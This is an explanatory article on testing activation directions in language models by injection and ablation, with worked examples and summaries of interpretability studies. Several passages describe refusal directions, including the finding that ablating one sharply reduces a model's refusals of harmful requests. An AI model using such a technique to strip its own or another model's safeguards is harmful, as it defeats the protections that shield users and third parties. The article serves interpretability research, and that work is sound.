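# Injection and ablation as causal tests of a direction in language-model activations, and why they can disagree

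## Directions in activation space and the two ways to test them

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between input and prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers called activations. Engineers specify how such a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out what the network has learned by studying its activations and how they produce its behaviour.

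Much of this work involves finding directions. A direction is a vector in activation space that seems to represent a concept, such as a sentiment, a political leaning or a tendency to refuse requests. Researchers test a candidate direction by injection and ablation. In injection, they add the direction to the activations while the model processes a neutral prompt (one that does not evoke the concept) and check whether the concept appears in the output. In ablation, they remove the direction while the model processes a concept prompt (one that does evoke the concept) and check whether the concept disappears. The two tests sometimes agree about a direction, but the mathematics does not guarantee that they will.

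### The residual stream and the next-token distribution

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector, its embedding. Each of a series of layers then computes a new vector at every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector already there. The running total at each position is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Below, h is the residual stream vector at one token position and one layer. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

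Layers exchange information only through the residual stream, so an edit to h at one layer can affect every layer after it. What a layer adds to the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of a transformer cancel earlier additions.

After the last layer the model converts h into a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

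p(x) = exp(z_x) / Σ_y exp(z_y)

These probabilities are the next-token distribution. To generate text, a program picks a token from the distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An intervention inside the network changes the generated text only by changing this distribution.

### What it means for a concept to have a direction

The idea that a direction can represent a concept is older than transformers. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites word vectors from 2013 in which "king" minus "queen" came out close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector carried the difference in gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this to say that a network represents a concept as a direction, and that the more strongly the concept is present, the further the activation extends along that direction. *A Unifying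 Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by writing the activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) likens the directions to sliders, thousands of which have some setting for any given input.

If v is a unit vector (a vector of length 1), the component of the activation vector h along v is the dot product h·v, found by multiplying their corresponding entries and adding the products. The component is a single number and can be negative.

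It is an open question how much of a network works this way. The strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples. Lee and colleagues list several, including the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. The weak version, that some features are directions, is well supported, but each result holds only for a particular model, layer, concept and set of prompts. The name researchers give a direction is always partly a guess, and the choice of concept can greatly affect the result. In one of the survey's cases, researchers trained linear probes (simple classifiers that predict a label from a weighted sum of the activation's entries) on a small GPT model of the board game Othello. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black discs from white ones, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers relabelled the discs as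 "mine" and "yours". The network did have a direction for the state of a square, but it encoded whose disc was there rather than the disc's colour.

### Computing a mean difference

The mean difference is the simplest of several ways to learn a direction from data. We run the model on a set of concept prompts and a set of neutral prompts, recording h at the same layer and at a comparable token position for each prompt. We then average the activations within each set, subtract the neutral average from the concept average, and divide the result by its length to get a unit vector.

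Suppose activations had only three entries. Two concept prompts give (5, 4, 1) and (3, 6, 3), with average (4, 5, 2). Two neutral prompts give (0, 2, 3) and (2, 0, 1), with average (1, 1, 2). The mean difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector is v = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) applies the same method to Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Jalal-Kamali gave the model 100 requests that conflicted mildly with values commonly trained into language models, such as a request to draft a message with an unkind premise. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali recorded the residual stream (8,192 entries in this model) at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. Using half of the prompts, he averaged the recordings for those that drew a clarifying question and subtracted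 the average for those that drew any other response. The difference is a candidate direction for asking the user to clarify.

### Why finding a direction is not enough

Any two batches of prompts have slightly different average activations, so the calculation always returns some direction. v also includes any other differences between the two batches, so if the concept prompts happen to be longer, v will partly encode length. Even if v reliably separates new prompts, that is only correlational evidence.

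Jalal-Kamali ran a control that shows how large this effect can be. A linear probe on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter model predicted which prompts would draw a clarifying question with a balanced accuracy of 0.87, where chance is 0.5. He then trained an identical probe on the activations of a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, which had produced none of the responses, and it still reached 0.72. The small model's activations cannot contain the large model's decision, so the second probe must have detected some property of the prompts, most likely that some of them were ambiguous. The remaining gap of about 14 points may reflect the large model's disposition, though part of it could come from the large model representing the prompts in more detail.

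Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the general problem using Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy, which separates questions about association from questions about intervention. An activation that predicts refusal may cause it, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that drives both the activation and the refusal. Observation alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between the formation of a representation h from the input and its use in producing the output.

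In practice, models do seem to form representations that they don't use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes an experiment that split a model's activations into many features and ranked them by how heavily a probe weighted them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. Perturbing the features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's readout but not the model's behaviour. Testing whether a model uses a direction therefore requires changing h along that direction and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

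### The two operations

Injection adds a chosen multiple α of the direction to the activation:

h → h + αv

Ablation subtracts exactly as much of the direction as the activation contains:

h → h − (h·v)v

If v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), as in the example above, and the activation is h = (2, 1, 3), then the component of h along v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 3 × 0 = 2.

Injection with α = 5 adds (3, 4, 0) to h and gives (5, 5, 3). The component is now 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, which is the old component plus α. Ablation subtracts 2v = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from the original h and gives (0.8, −0.6, 3). The component is now 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Neither operation changes the part of h perpendicular to v, so the third entry stays at 3.

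The experimenter sets the size of an injection by choosing α, but the size of an ablation depends on the activation's component along v. Ablating the injected vector (5, 5, 3) would subtract 7v, rather than the 2v subtracted from the original, and give the same result, (0.8, −0.6, 3). Ablation therefore erases every difference between activations that differ only along v, whereas an injection can be undone exactly by subtracting αv.

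Researchers also tend to inject and ablate in different places. Jalal-Kamali injected at layer 40 of 80, at every token position, but ablated at all 80 layers, because later layers can write a component back after a single projection has removed it. His largest injection had α = 12. The median length of h at layer 40 was 12.1, so that added vector was about as long as a typical activation there.

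### Measuring the effect

For some concepts the effect is a behaviour that one can count, such as the share of responses that refuse. In other experiments researchers compare the next-token distribution with and without the intervention, and the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With p for the distribution without the intervention and q for the distribution with it,

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_x p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) )

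where the sum runs over every token x in the vocabulary. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat.

Suppose the model has only two possible continuations of "The soup is", "hot" and "cold", and gives each a probability of 0.5. An intervention shifts this to 0.9 for "hot" and 0.1 for "cold". The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. Individual terms can be negative, like the first one here, but the total is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The result also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping them in this example gives 0.37 nats.

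A single divergence value covers only one token position, so researchers average over many. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) has the unmodified model write a response, runs both the unmodified and modified models over that text, and averages the divergence over its tokens. Because both models process identical text, an early change of wording cannot grow into a large difference later. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) instead averages the divergence over a set of neutral sentences to gauge how much an intervention disturbs predictions unrelated to the concept.

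### Sufficiency and necessity

Researchers usually read injection and ablation as complementary tests. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) state in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* that injection tests whether a direction is sufficient to induce a behaviour, and that ablation provides evidence that it is necessary. On this reading, v is sufficient if adding it produces a behaviour the model would not otherwise have shown, and necessary if removing it stops a behaviour the model would otherwise have shown.

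Both tests agreed in the case of refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models that they called both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones.

Jalal-Kamali got agreement as well. Injection at α = 12 raised the share of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts from 40% to 86%, and α = −12 brought it down to zero. Ablation cut the count from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50, and from 23 to 5 when he swapped the training and test halves. This is decent evidence that the model uses the direction, but as a test of sufficiency it is weaker than it looks, because the prompts already drew clarifying questions 40% of the time with no injection at all. (The tests commonly differ in their prompts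 as well as in their formulas; here they did not.)

Later evidence qualifies the usual reading. Agreement between the two tests on one kind of refusal does not carry over to another. Wang and colleagues confirmed that a single direction controls safety refusals in two smaller models, but even five directions together did not reliably control refusal in general contexts, such as a harmless question paired with an instruction to refuse everything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) words the reading more carefully: "Ablation suggests necessity on a distribution; steering suggests sufficiency in a context" (steering is another name for injection). It also warns that an injection may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. A successful injection therefore shows that later layers respond to v, but not that the model ordinarily arrives at the behaviour through v.

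Ablation is also an incomplete test, because removing a direction may not remove the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) fitted new probes at the same layer after ablation, and they recovered the label as accurately as the old ones had. In one transformer on a bracket-matching task, accuracy was 1.000 both before and after. A behaviour that survives ablation may therefore depend on information that the projection left behind.

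## What injection into a neutral prompt measures

Injecting a direction into a neutral prompt measures how the rest of the network responds when h moves along v. The dose of an intervention is the signed distance it moves the activation along the direction, which is α for an injection. Injection results are hard to interpret mainly because the procedure doesn't keep α within the range that the model produces on its own.

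### The steps of an injection

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, ran injections with an unusually simple prompt and readout. Each prompt listed nine short, neutral, numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly". The researchers disturbed the activations of OLMo 3 32B, an open model with 64 layers, at one of these sentences, and the prompt ended by asking the model which sentence they had altered.

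To get a concept direction, they recorded the residual stream while the model read a word such as "volcanoes", subtracted the average over 99 other words, and scaled the result to length 1. In half of the trials they used a random direction instead. They then picked one layer and one sentence, and added the same multiple of the direction at every word of that sentence. The model then ran as usual, and attention carried the disturbance to later positions, including the last one. At that last position, they compared the model's scores for the digits 1 to 9 and took the highest-scoring digit as its answer, so a random guess would be right one time in nine.

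All of these choices vary between experiments. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, add the vector at every position of the prompt. They also found that injecting it in middle or late layers, rather than early ones, favours words closer in meaning to the concept.

### Calibrating the strength

A value of α means little until we know how long the injected vector is and how long the activations are that it joins. Rubin and colleagues measure the median length r of the residual stream over the sentence tokens at the chosen layer, and inject

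h → h + α r v

With this convention, α = 1 adds a vector as long as a typical token's activation, and α = 4 adds one four times as long. Other experiments can be compared on the same scale. One earlier study injected a unit vector with a coefficient of 5 at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where Rubin and colleagues measured a typical activation length of 2.464, so the injected vector was about twice that length. Jalal-Kamali's largest injection was about one activation length. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) calibrates slightly differently, scaling the injected vector with the length of the particular activation that receives it.

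Other researchers skip the normalisation and multiply the raw difference between activations by α. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the concept vectors for Gemma3-27B have an average length of 4,664, so the usual setting of α = 4 adds a vector about 18,700 long. In this convention, α is arguably more useful because it gives the size of the injection as a multiple of the direction's contrast, the difference between the mean components along v on concept prompts and on neutral prompts. In the three-entry example above, the contrast was 5, the length of the mean difference before normalisation. If we inject the raw mean difference, α = 1 moves the activation by exactly the contrast, and α = 4 moves it four times as far as the concept does on average.

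The two measures can differ greatly for the same injection. An added vector may be small relative to the whole activation but many times as large as the contrast, because most of an activation's length usually has nothing to do with the concept.

Neither yardstick equalises the effect. Rubin and colleagues caution that injections of the same relative length may not disrupt the computation equally. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that some directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as others, measured by KL divergence, so a dose that has no effect along one direction can be overwhelming along another.

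### The flat region at small doses

Small injections usually have very little effect on the output. In 2024, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported "activation plateaus" in GPT-2, where the output at first barely changed as they increased the size of a disturbance. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes the same phenomenon by dividing activations into regions. Changes within a region hardly affect the output, while a small step across a boundary can change it sharply. Randomly initialised networks show no such regions, and the boundaries grow sharper with training and model size.

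Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured where the flat region ends. They rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding a vector, which kept its length constant so that no effect could come from a change in length. A rotation by 30° moves the activation by 2 sin 15° ≈ 0.52 of its own length. They made the rotation at an early layer and measured how far the residual stream had moved at the second-to-last layer. This distance stayed near zero at first and then climbed, whereas if the later layers responded linearly, it would grow from the start, roughly in proportion to the angle for small angles. The angle at which the distance crosses a set threshold is the plateau-breaking angle.

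How soon an injection leaves the flat region depends on its direction. In preliminary experiments on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-1.7B, injections along mean-difference directions (for example, from English to Mandarin text) left it at much smaller angles than injections along random directions. The experiments also tested directions from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many researchers had hoped that these dictionary directions were the ones the model uses, but they behaved mostly like the random ones.

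The full paper complicates that comparison by using a different measure. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took pairs of directions and tested mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the amounts of each direction in the mixture, scaled so that either direction alone leaves the flat region at 1. They fitted the boundary of the region with the curve

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p = 2, the boundary is a circle, and a mixture crosses it at the same scaled dose as a pure direction. If p is larger, an even mixture needs a scaled dose 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large. The average p was 2.42 for mean-difference directions, 2.28 for the most active sparse-autoencoder directions and 2.03 for random ones, so the sparse-autoencoder directions are special by this measure. The effect is small but consistent. At p = 2.42, an even mixture needs a dose only about 6% larger than a pure direction does, and p stayed above 2 for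 mean-difference directions in all six models tested.

The reason for the flat region is unsettled. The theory behind the paper is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so each active feature leaks a little into the others, and later layers must suppress this noise while letting real features through. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that the flat region could instead reflect a general robustness unrelated to individual features. Under either explanation, we learn almost nothing about v from injecting a dose inside the flat region.

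### The rise, and then broken text

Past the flat region, the concept appears in the model's output. Given the prompt "The other day I met someone who", the unmodified Gemma-2-9B wrote about a man interested in moving to Austin, Texas. After Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated the activation 30° towards poverty, the model wrote about a man too poor to buy food.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived the rest of the curve for a simplified transformer and checked it on eleven language models. For each dose, they sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of completions with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the dose increased, but the probability of an individual word usually rises to a peak and then falls as a few other words come to dominate. Injection also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary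 text. This harm grows with the square of the dose near zero, so small doses do little harm, and it levels off at very large doses.

It levels off because the output eventually stops depending on the prompt. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so what the layers add to the residual stream stays bounded while αv grows without limit. The final rescaling then leaves almost nothing except v. With h = (2, 1, 3) and v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the earlier example, an injection of α = 1000 gives (602, 801, 3), which has the direction (0.601, 0.799, 0.003). The 3 that distinguished this activation from others now has almost no effect on the direction. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues injected a "joy" vector at α = 200, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter" regardless of the prompt. In some cases the most likely token was a punctuation mark, and the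 text degenerated so much that the measured presence of the concept fell again.

Generated text becomes incoherent well before that limit. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), responses stayed coherent up to a coefficient of 0.4, applied at every layer, and turned to gibberish beyond it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that coherence fell with injection strength in both a Qwen and a Llama model, over strengths between 3 and 11. Its detection rates exclude garbled responses, which is reasonable, but it means that the rate at a high strength describes only the responses that stayed coherent. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) offers the plausible explanation that a strong injection pushes activations outside the range on which the later layers were trained.

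### Where the added vector acts

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced which parts of the network an injected vector acts through. They added a refusal direction on harmless requests and subtracted it on harmful ones, in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B.

An attention head separately computes a pattern, which determines which earlier tokens it draws on, and values, which determine what information it copies from them. Cheng and colleagues ran the model with the injection while freezing either the patterns or the values as they were without it. Freezing the patterns moved the compliance rate back by only 8.83 percentage points on average, while freezing the values moved it back by 64 points. Hiding the added vector from the MLPs (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) moved it back by 45 points. The injection therefore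 changed what attention copied and what the MLPs computed, but barely changed which tokens the heads drew on.

This helps explain how an injection can work on a prompt unrelated to the concept. When a head's value computation reads the added vector directly, the result is the same on every prompt, apart from a positive scaling factor, so no token in the prompt has to supply the concept.

Cheng and colleagues also found that about 10% of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. Refusal vectors from three different training methods used almost the same connections, even though the vectors were not very similar (cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42). So quite different directions can pass an injection test by acting through nearly the same connections, and passing does not show that any one of them is the direction the model itself uses. The study covers only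 one concept and one layer per model, and the finding may not hold for other concepts.

### Doses far larger than natural changes

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared the dose of successful injections with the change that the task itself makes. Their prompts gave ten worked examples of a task, such as English words with their Spanish translations, and then a new word. In place of a neutral prompt, they used a shuffled version that reassigned the translations among the same words, so the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They injected a function vector at the last token of this shuffled prompt, at one layer. A function vector is the average output of the attention heads that contribute most to the task, recorded here on correct prompts.

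The natural change at that point is the activation on the correct prompt minus the activation on the matching shuffled prompt. Its median length was 2.74 in Qwen2.5-7B, where the task was putting verbs into the past tense, and 0.78 in Llama-3.1-8B, where it was translation. At the strengths chosen in a separate calibration, the function vectors were 210.80 and 20.22 long, or 77 and 26 times the median natural change.

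An intervention's score is how much it raised the log-probability of the right answer relative to a wrong one, as a fraction of the gain from copying the last token's activations from the correct prompt at every remaining layer. At full strength, the function vectors scored 0.544 in Qwen and 0.824 in Llama. Scaled down to the length of the natural change, they scored 0.007 and 0.017. Copying the correct prompt's activation at the injection layer alone scored 0.014 and −0.015. The model's natural state at that layer was not enough to produce the behaviour, so the full-strength injection cannot have worked by recreating that state.

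A vector this long might work regardless of its direction, so Shih and colleagues scaled other directions to the same length as the function vector. The scores below include 95% intervals.

| Direction injected, all of equal length | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 0.544 (0.384 to 0.720) | 0.824 (0.596 to 1.084) |
| Natural change on the same prompt | 0.612 (0.391 to 0.856) | −0.101 (−0.325 to 0.094) |
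| Average natural change on other prompts | 0.613 (0.332 to 0.933) | 0.085 (−0.085 to 0.244) |
| Function vector for a different task | 0.665 (0.505 to 0.841) | −0.028 (−0.269 to 0.192) |
| Random direction | 0.175 (0.090 to 0.270) | −0.316 (−0.501 to −0.174) |

In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked. In Qwen, a vector for the wrong task worked at least as well, so the fact that the right one worked is weak evidence about what it represents. A random direction did much less in Qwen, so a comparison with random directions alone would have made the function vector look specific. The contrast between the models may not generalise, because the experiment used only one task and one layer in each, both chosen because injection worked there.

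In one of two further tests of what the vector was doing, Shih and colleagues gave the answers arbitrary labels and swapped which label was correct, leaving the task unchanged. A vector that carried something like "the correct answer" should favour whichever label is correct. They split the vector's effect into a part that followed the correct answer and a part that stayed with the same literal label. The part that followed the correct answer was negative in both models (−0.315 in Qwen and −0.250 in Llama), so on average the vector pushed slightly away from the correct label. The part that stayed with the literal label was −1.094 in Qwen and 0.225 in Llama. Without any injection, Qwen followed the swapped labels on 93.3% of pairs and Llama on 70.3%, so a misunderstanding of the labels is unlikely to explain the failure, at least in Qwen.

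In the other test, they added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The effect disappeared in all fourteen cases unless they subtracted the vector late in the network, around layers 22–24 in Qwen and 18–25 in Llama. If the layers in between had turned the vector into a lasting representation of the task, the effect should have survived, so the models were still depending on the added vector itself.

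### What positive and null results support

A positive result shows that adding the direction at the injection point can produce the behavior on that prompt and at that dose, but not that the direction normally produces it.

Shih and colleagues also ran an experiment that could distinguish these. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. Part of the state was a single bit that depended on the order of the moves. They then edited the model's internal record of that bit, leaving the written text alone. If the model uses the record, its next state should be the result of applying the next move to the edited state. The model produced that result in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another, against about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the prediction changed to match. This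 is much stronger evidence of use than an ordinary injection provides, because the correct result of the edit depended on the next move, and the model usually produced it.

They then injected a function vector into the same model, under the first set of rules. The injection produced the intended next state in 64.3% of new cases, so its effect on behaviour looks similar to that of the edit. But only 5.7–13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the part of activation space that held the record. The injection produced much the same output mostly by other means, although later layers may have converted some of the vector into the record.

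A null result has more possible explanations. The dose may have been inside the flat region, or so large that the text became incoherent before the concept could appear. The injection may also have had an effect that doesn't show in sampled text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues point out that an injection can raise the probability of concept words several times over while they remain too unlikely to be sampled. Comparing next-token probabilities instead of sampled text avoids this problem.

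The result also depends on the injection layer. At α = 4, OLMo 3 32B answered correctly in 89.6% of trials when Rubin and colleagues injected at the first layer, but in only 37.7% when they injected six layers later. With the later injection, a linear probe at the last token still identified the altered sentence 83.1% of the time, so the disturbance had usually reached a position where the model could have used it. The gap between probe and model was clearer at an early training checkpoint, where the probe was right 98.3% of the time while the model answered at chance.

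A null result therefore counts against v only if it holds at several layers and at doses ranging from those that barely change the output to those that make the text incoherent. Even then, v may still contribute to the behaviour, but only in combination with something that a neutral prompt lacks.

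## What ablation from a concept prompt measures

Ablating a direction v on a concept prompt measures how the output changes when the activation's component along v becomes zero. The ablation formula, h − (h·v)v, is the injection formula with α = −(h·v), so ablation is an injection whose strength depends on the prompt.

### A dose set by the prompt

In the earlier example, with v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), ablation gave the activation (2, 1, 3) a dose of −2. The activation (4, −3, 3) has a component of 4 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.8 = 0, so ablation leaves it unchanged. The activation (−2, −1, 3) has a component of −2, so ablation gives it a dose of +2.

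Ablation thus has no effect wherever the component is zero, even if the model relies on v. Suppose the mean component is 0 on concept prompts and −3 on neutral ones. The direction separates the two sets, and an injection of 3 would move a typical neutral prompt to the concept mean. But ablating v on a typical concept prompt changes nothing. If the means were −12 and −15 instead, ablation would add 12 to the concept prompts and push them further from the neutral ones. The experimenter might then see the concept grow stronger after ablation.

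Ablation also changes the activation more when the component along v is larger. That component, h·v, combines contributions from the concept, any property that accompanied the concept in the prompts, and anything all prompts share along v, and ablation removes the total. Ablating a direction nearly perpendicular to the activation changes the activation very little, which may be why ablating a random direction barely changed the number of clarifying questions in Jalal-Kamali's experiment (from 21 to 19 of 50 in one split, and not at all in the other).

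### Zero is not neutral

Suppose the mean component along v is 15 on concept prompts and 12 on neutral prompts, so the contrast is 3. Ablation reduces the component to 0. On the average concept prompt, this subtracts 15, which is five times the contrast, and leaves the component 12 below the neutral mean. Ablation also subtracts 12 on the average neutral prompt, which has no concept to remove.

Numbers like these can arise because the activations at a given layer share a large average vector, and the mean difference can point partly along it. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) shows that last-layer activations cluster far from the origin, so projecting out a direction that overlaps with their average vector also changes predictions on unrelated text.

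One alternative is to replace the component with its neutral mean instead of zero:

h → h − (h·v − 12)v

This subtracts 3 from the average concept prompt and nothing from the average neutral one. An individual activation with a component of 16 loses 4.

Ablation sets every activation's component along v to 0, and replacement by the neutral mean sets it to 12. Both remove the same information, because the component no longer varies between activations. If ablation stops the behaviour and replacement by the neutral mean doesn't, the cause must be ablation's extra shift of 12, not the loss of information along v. Perhaps the shift gives later layers an input unlike any in training.

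### One layer or every layer

Ablating a direction at one layer removes only the component that the residual stream has along it at that point. Suppose the first 40 layers of an 80-layer model build up a component of 15 and the last 40 add another 5. After an ablation at layer 40, the component is zero there but can reach 5 by the end, or more if later layers recompute the concept from the rest of the activation. Ablating at every layer removes each layer's addition too.

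*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* contains a clear case of rebuilding. A looped transformer runs the same block of layers several times, so a later pass can restore what an earlier one lost. In a looped model called Ouro, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed the direction for a word on which the answer depended. Removing it throughout the chosen layers left 71% of the answers unchanged, but removing it in the second loop alone left all 42 unchanged. The concept did matter in that loop, or at least something close to it did, because removing ten directions there left only 6 of the 42 answers. (The ten were the directions that best reconstructed the whole activation, so some of this loss may reflect the size of the edit.)

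Rebuilding also makes it harder to compare layers. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) points out that an ablation close to the point of measurement leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. A late layer can therefore look more important than an early one merely because fewer layers come after it.

Ablating at more layers doesn't always suppress a concept more. *Geometric Evolution Maps* estimated a separate direction at each of several sites and ablated all of them together. On some models this suppressed the concept more than ablating the best single site, but it did not in any of the 15 cases on Pythia-6.9B or the 11 on GPT-2 XL. One possible explanation is that the first ablation shifts the activations at later layers, so directions estimated in the unmodified model no longer fit. The experiment could not distinguish this from a real interaction between the sites.

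Ablation at every layer is also a poor match for an injection at one. The 80 ablations in Jalal-Kamali's experiment all used a direction learned at layer 40, and the same vector may represent something quite different at layer 3. An injection at layer 40 also tests only whether later layers respond to v, whereas ablation at every layer tests whether any layer depends on v. If only the first 30 layers use v, it can fail the injection test and pass the ablation test without contradiction.

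### Amnesic probing and LEACE

Some researchers try to remove everything a linear probe could use to detect a concept, rather than a single chosen direction. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to test whether a model uses a property that a probe can read. They erased grammatical properties from the last layer of BERT, a Google language model with 768-entry activations, and measured how well it could still predict words.

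Their erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the property, projects out the directions the classifier relies on, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. For coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, this took 264 directions. BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 61.9%, compared with 89.7% after the removal of 264 random directions. (Accuracy started so high because the word to be predicted was visible in the input.)

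A probe identified the starts of phrases with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common label. But erasing this property left word-prediction accuracy at 94.2%, slightly higher than before. BERT wasn't using the information present at that layer, though it may have used it earlier.

The method's weakness is how much it removes. To erase syntactic dependency labels (the grammatical relations between words), Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of the 768 dimensions, which leaves little of the activation. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and compared INLP with two methods that change the activation less, mean projection and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure). Mean projection removes one direction per class, from the average of all other classes to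 the average of that class. With two classes, this is the same as ablating the mean difference.

The table gives BERT's word-prediction accuracy after each erasure and, in brackets, its accuracy after an equal number of random directions were removed. Accuracy without erasure was 94.12%.

| Property erased | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 (4.67) | 79.49 (93.98) | 86.82 (93.71) |
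| Fine parts of speech | 14.60 (4.86) | 65.39 (93.85) | 70.96 (94.01) |
| Coarse parts of speech | 72.95 (90.21) | 86.87 (94.05) | 90.18 (93.95) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses those two. Mean projection and LEACE, which are gentler, do provide evidence that BERT uses all three, but the effects are smaller. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowers performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, so most of the drop with INLP probably came from other information that it also removed.

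Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the method from a theorem. No linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a label, under any of a broad class of losses, exactly when every class has the same mean activation. To erase a concept from linear classifiers, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal, and LEACE does so with the smallest possible average change to the activations. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula is

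r(h) = h − σ · [σᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [σᵀΣ⁻¹σ]

Here μ is the mean of all activations, Σ is their covariance matrix, and σ is the covariance between the activation and the label, which points along the mean difference. LEACE therefore moves h along the same line as an ablation of the mean difference, but by a different amount, because it measures h from the overall mean instead of from zero and the factor Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to variation unrelated to the concept. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is equivalent to LEACE if the activations have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, but real activations rarely come close to meeting either condition.

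With class means of 15 and 12 and equally many prompts of each kind, the overall mean is 13.5. LEACE moves both class means to 13.5, so it subtracts an average of 1.5 from the concept prompts, while ablation subtracts an average of 15.

The choice of erasure method can change which layer seems to matter most for a concept. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time, INLP did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and did the most harm at layer 11.

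LEACE changes activations so little that it can also be applied at every layer, which is called concept scrubbing. Concept scrubbing fits the first layer's erasure, runs the erased activations through to the next layer, fits that layer's erasure on the result, and so on. This avoids the mismatch between stored directions and shifted activations. Scrubbing part-of-speech information raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. In Pythia 12B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.62 to 3.20. That is worse than the 2.66 from guessing by word frequency alone, so missing grammatical information probably doesn't explain all of the damage in that model.

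### What a single projection leaves behind

By the theorem, a single projection erases a two-class concept from linear classifiers only if it removes the whole mean difference. If v comes from a probe or from a different set of prompts, it will usually point in a slightly different direction. Suppose the mean difference is (3, 4, 0), as in the earlier example, and we ablate (0, 1, 0). Although the two directions have a high cosine similarity of 0.8, the class means still differ by (3, 0, 0), which is 60% of the original distance. A new probe can use this remaining difference to detect the concept. INLP needs multiple rounds for the same reason. In the BERT replication by Belrose and colleagues, a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common label after 20 rounds of INLP had removed 360 dimensions, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions to prevent this.

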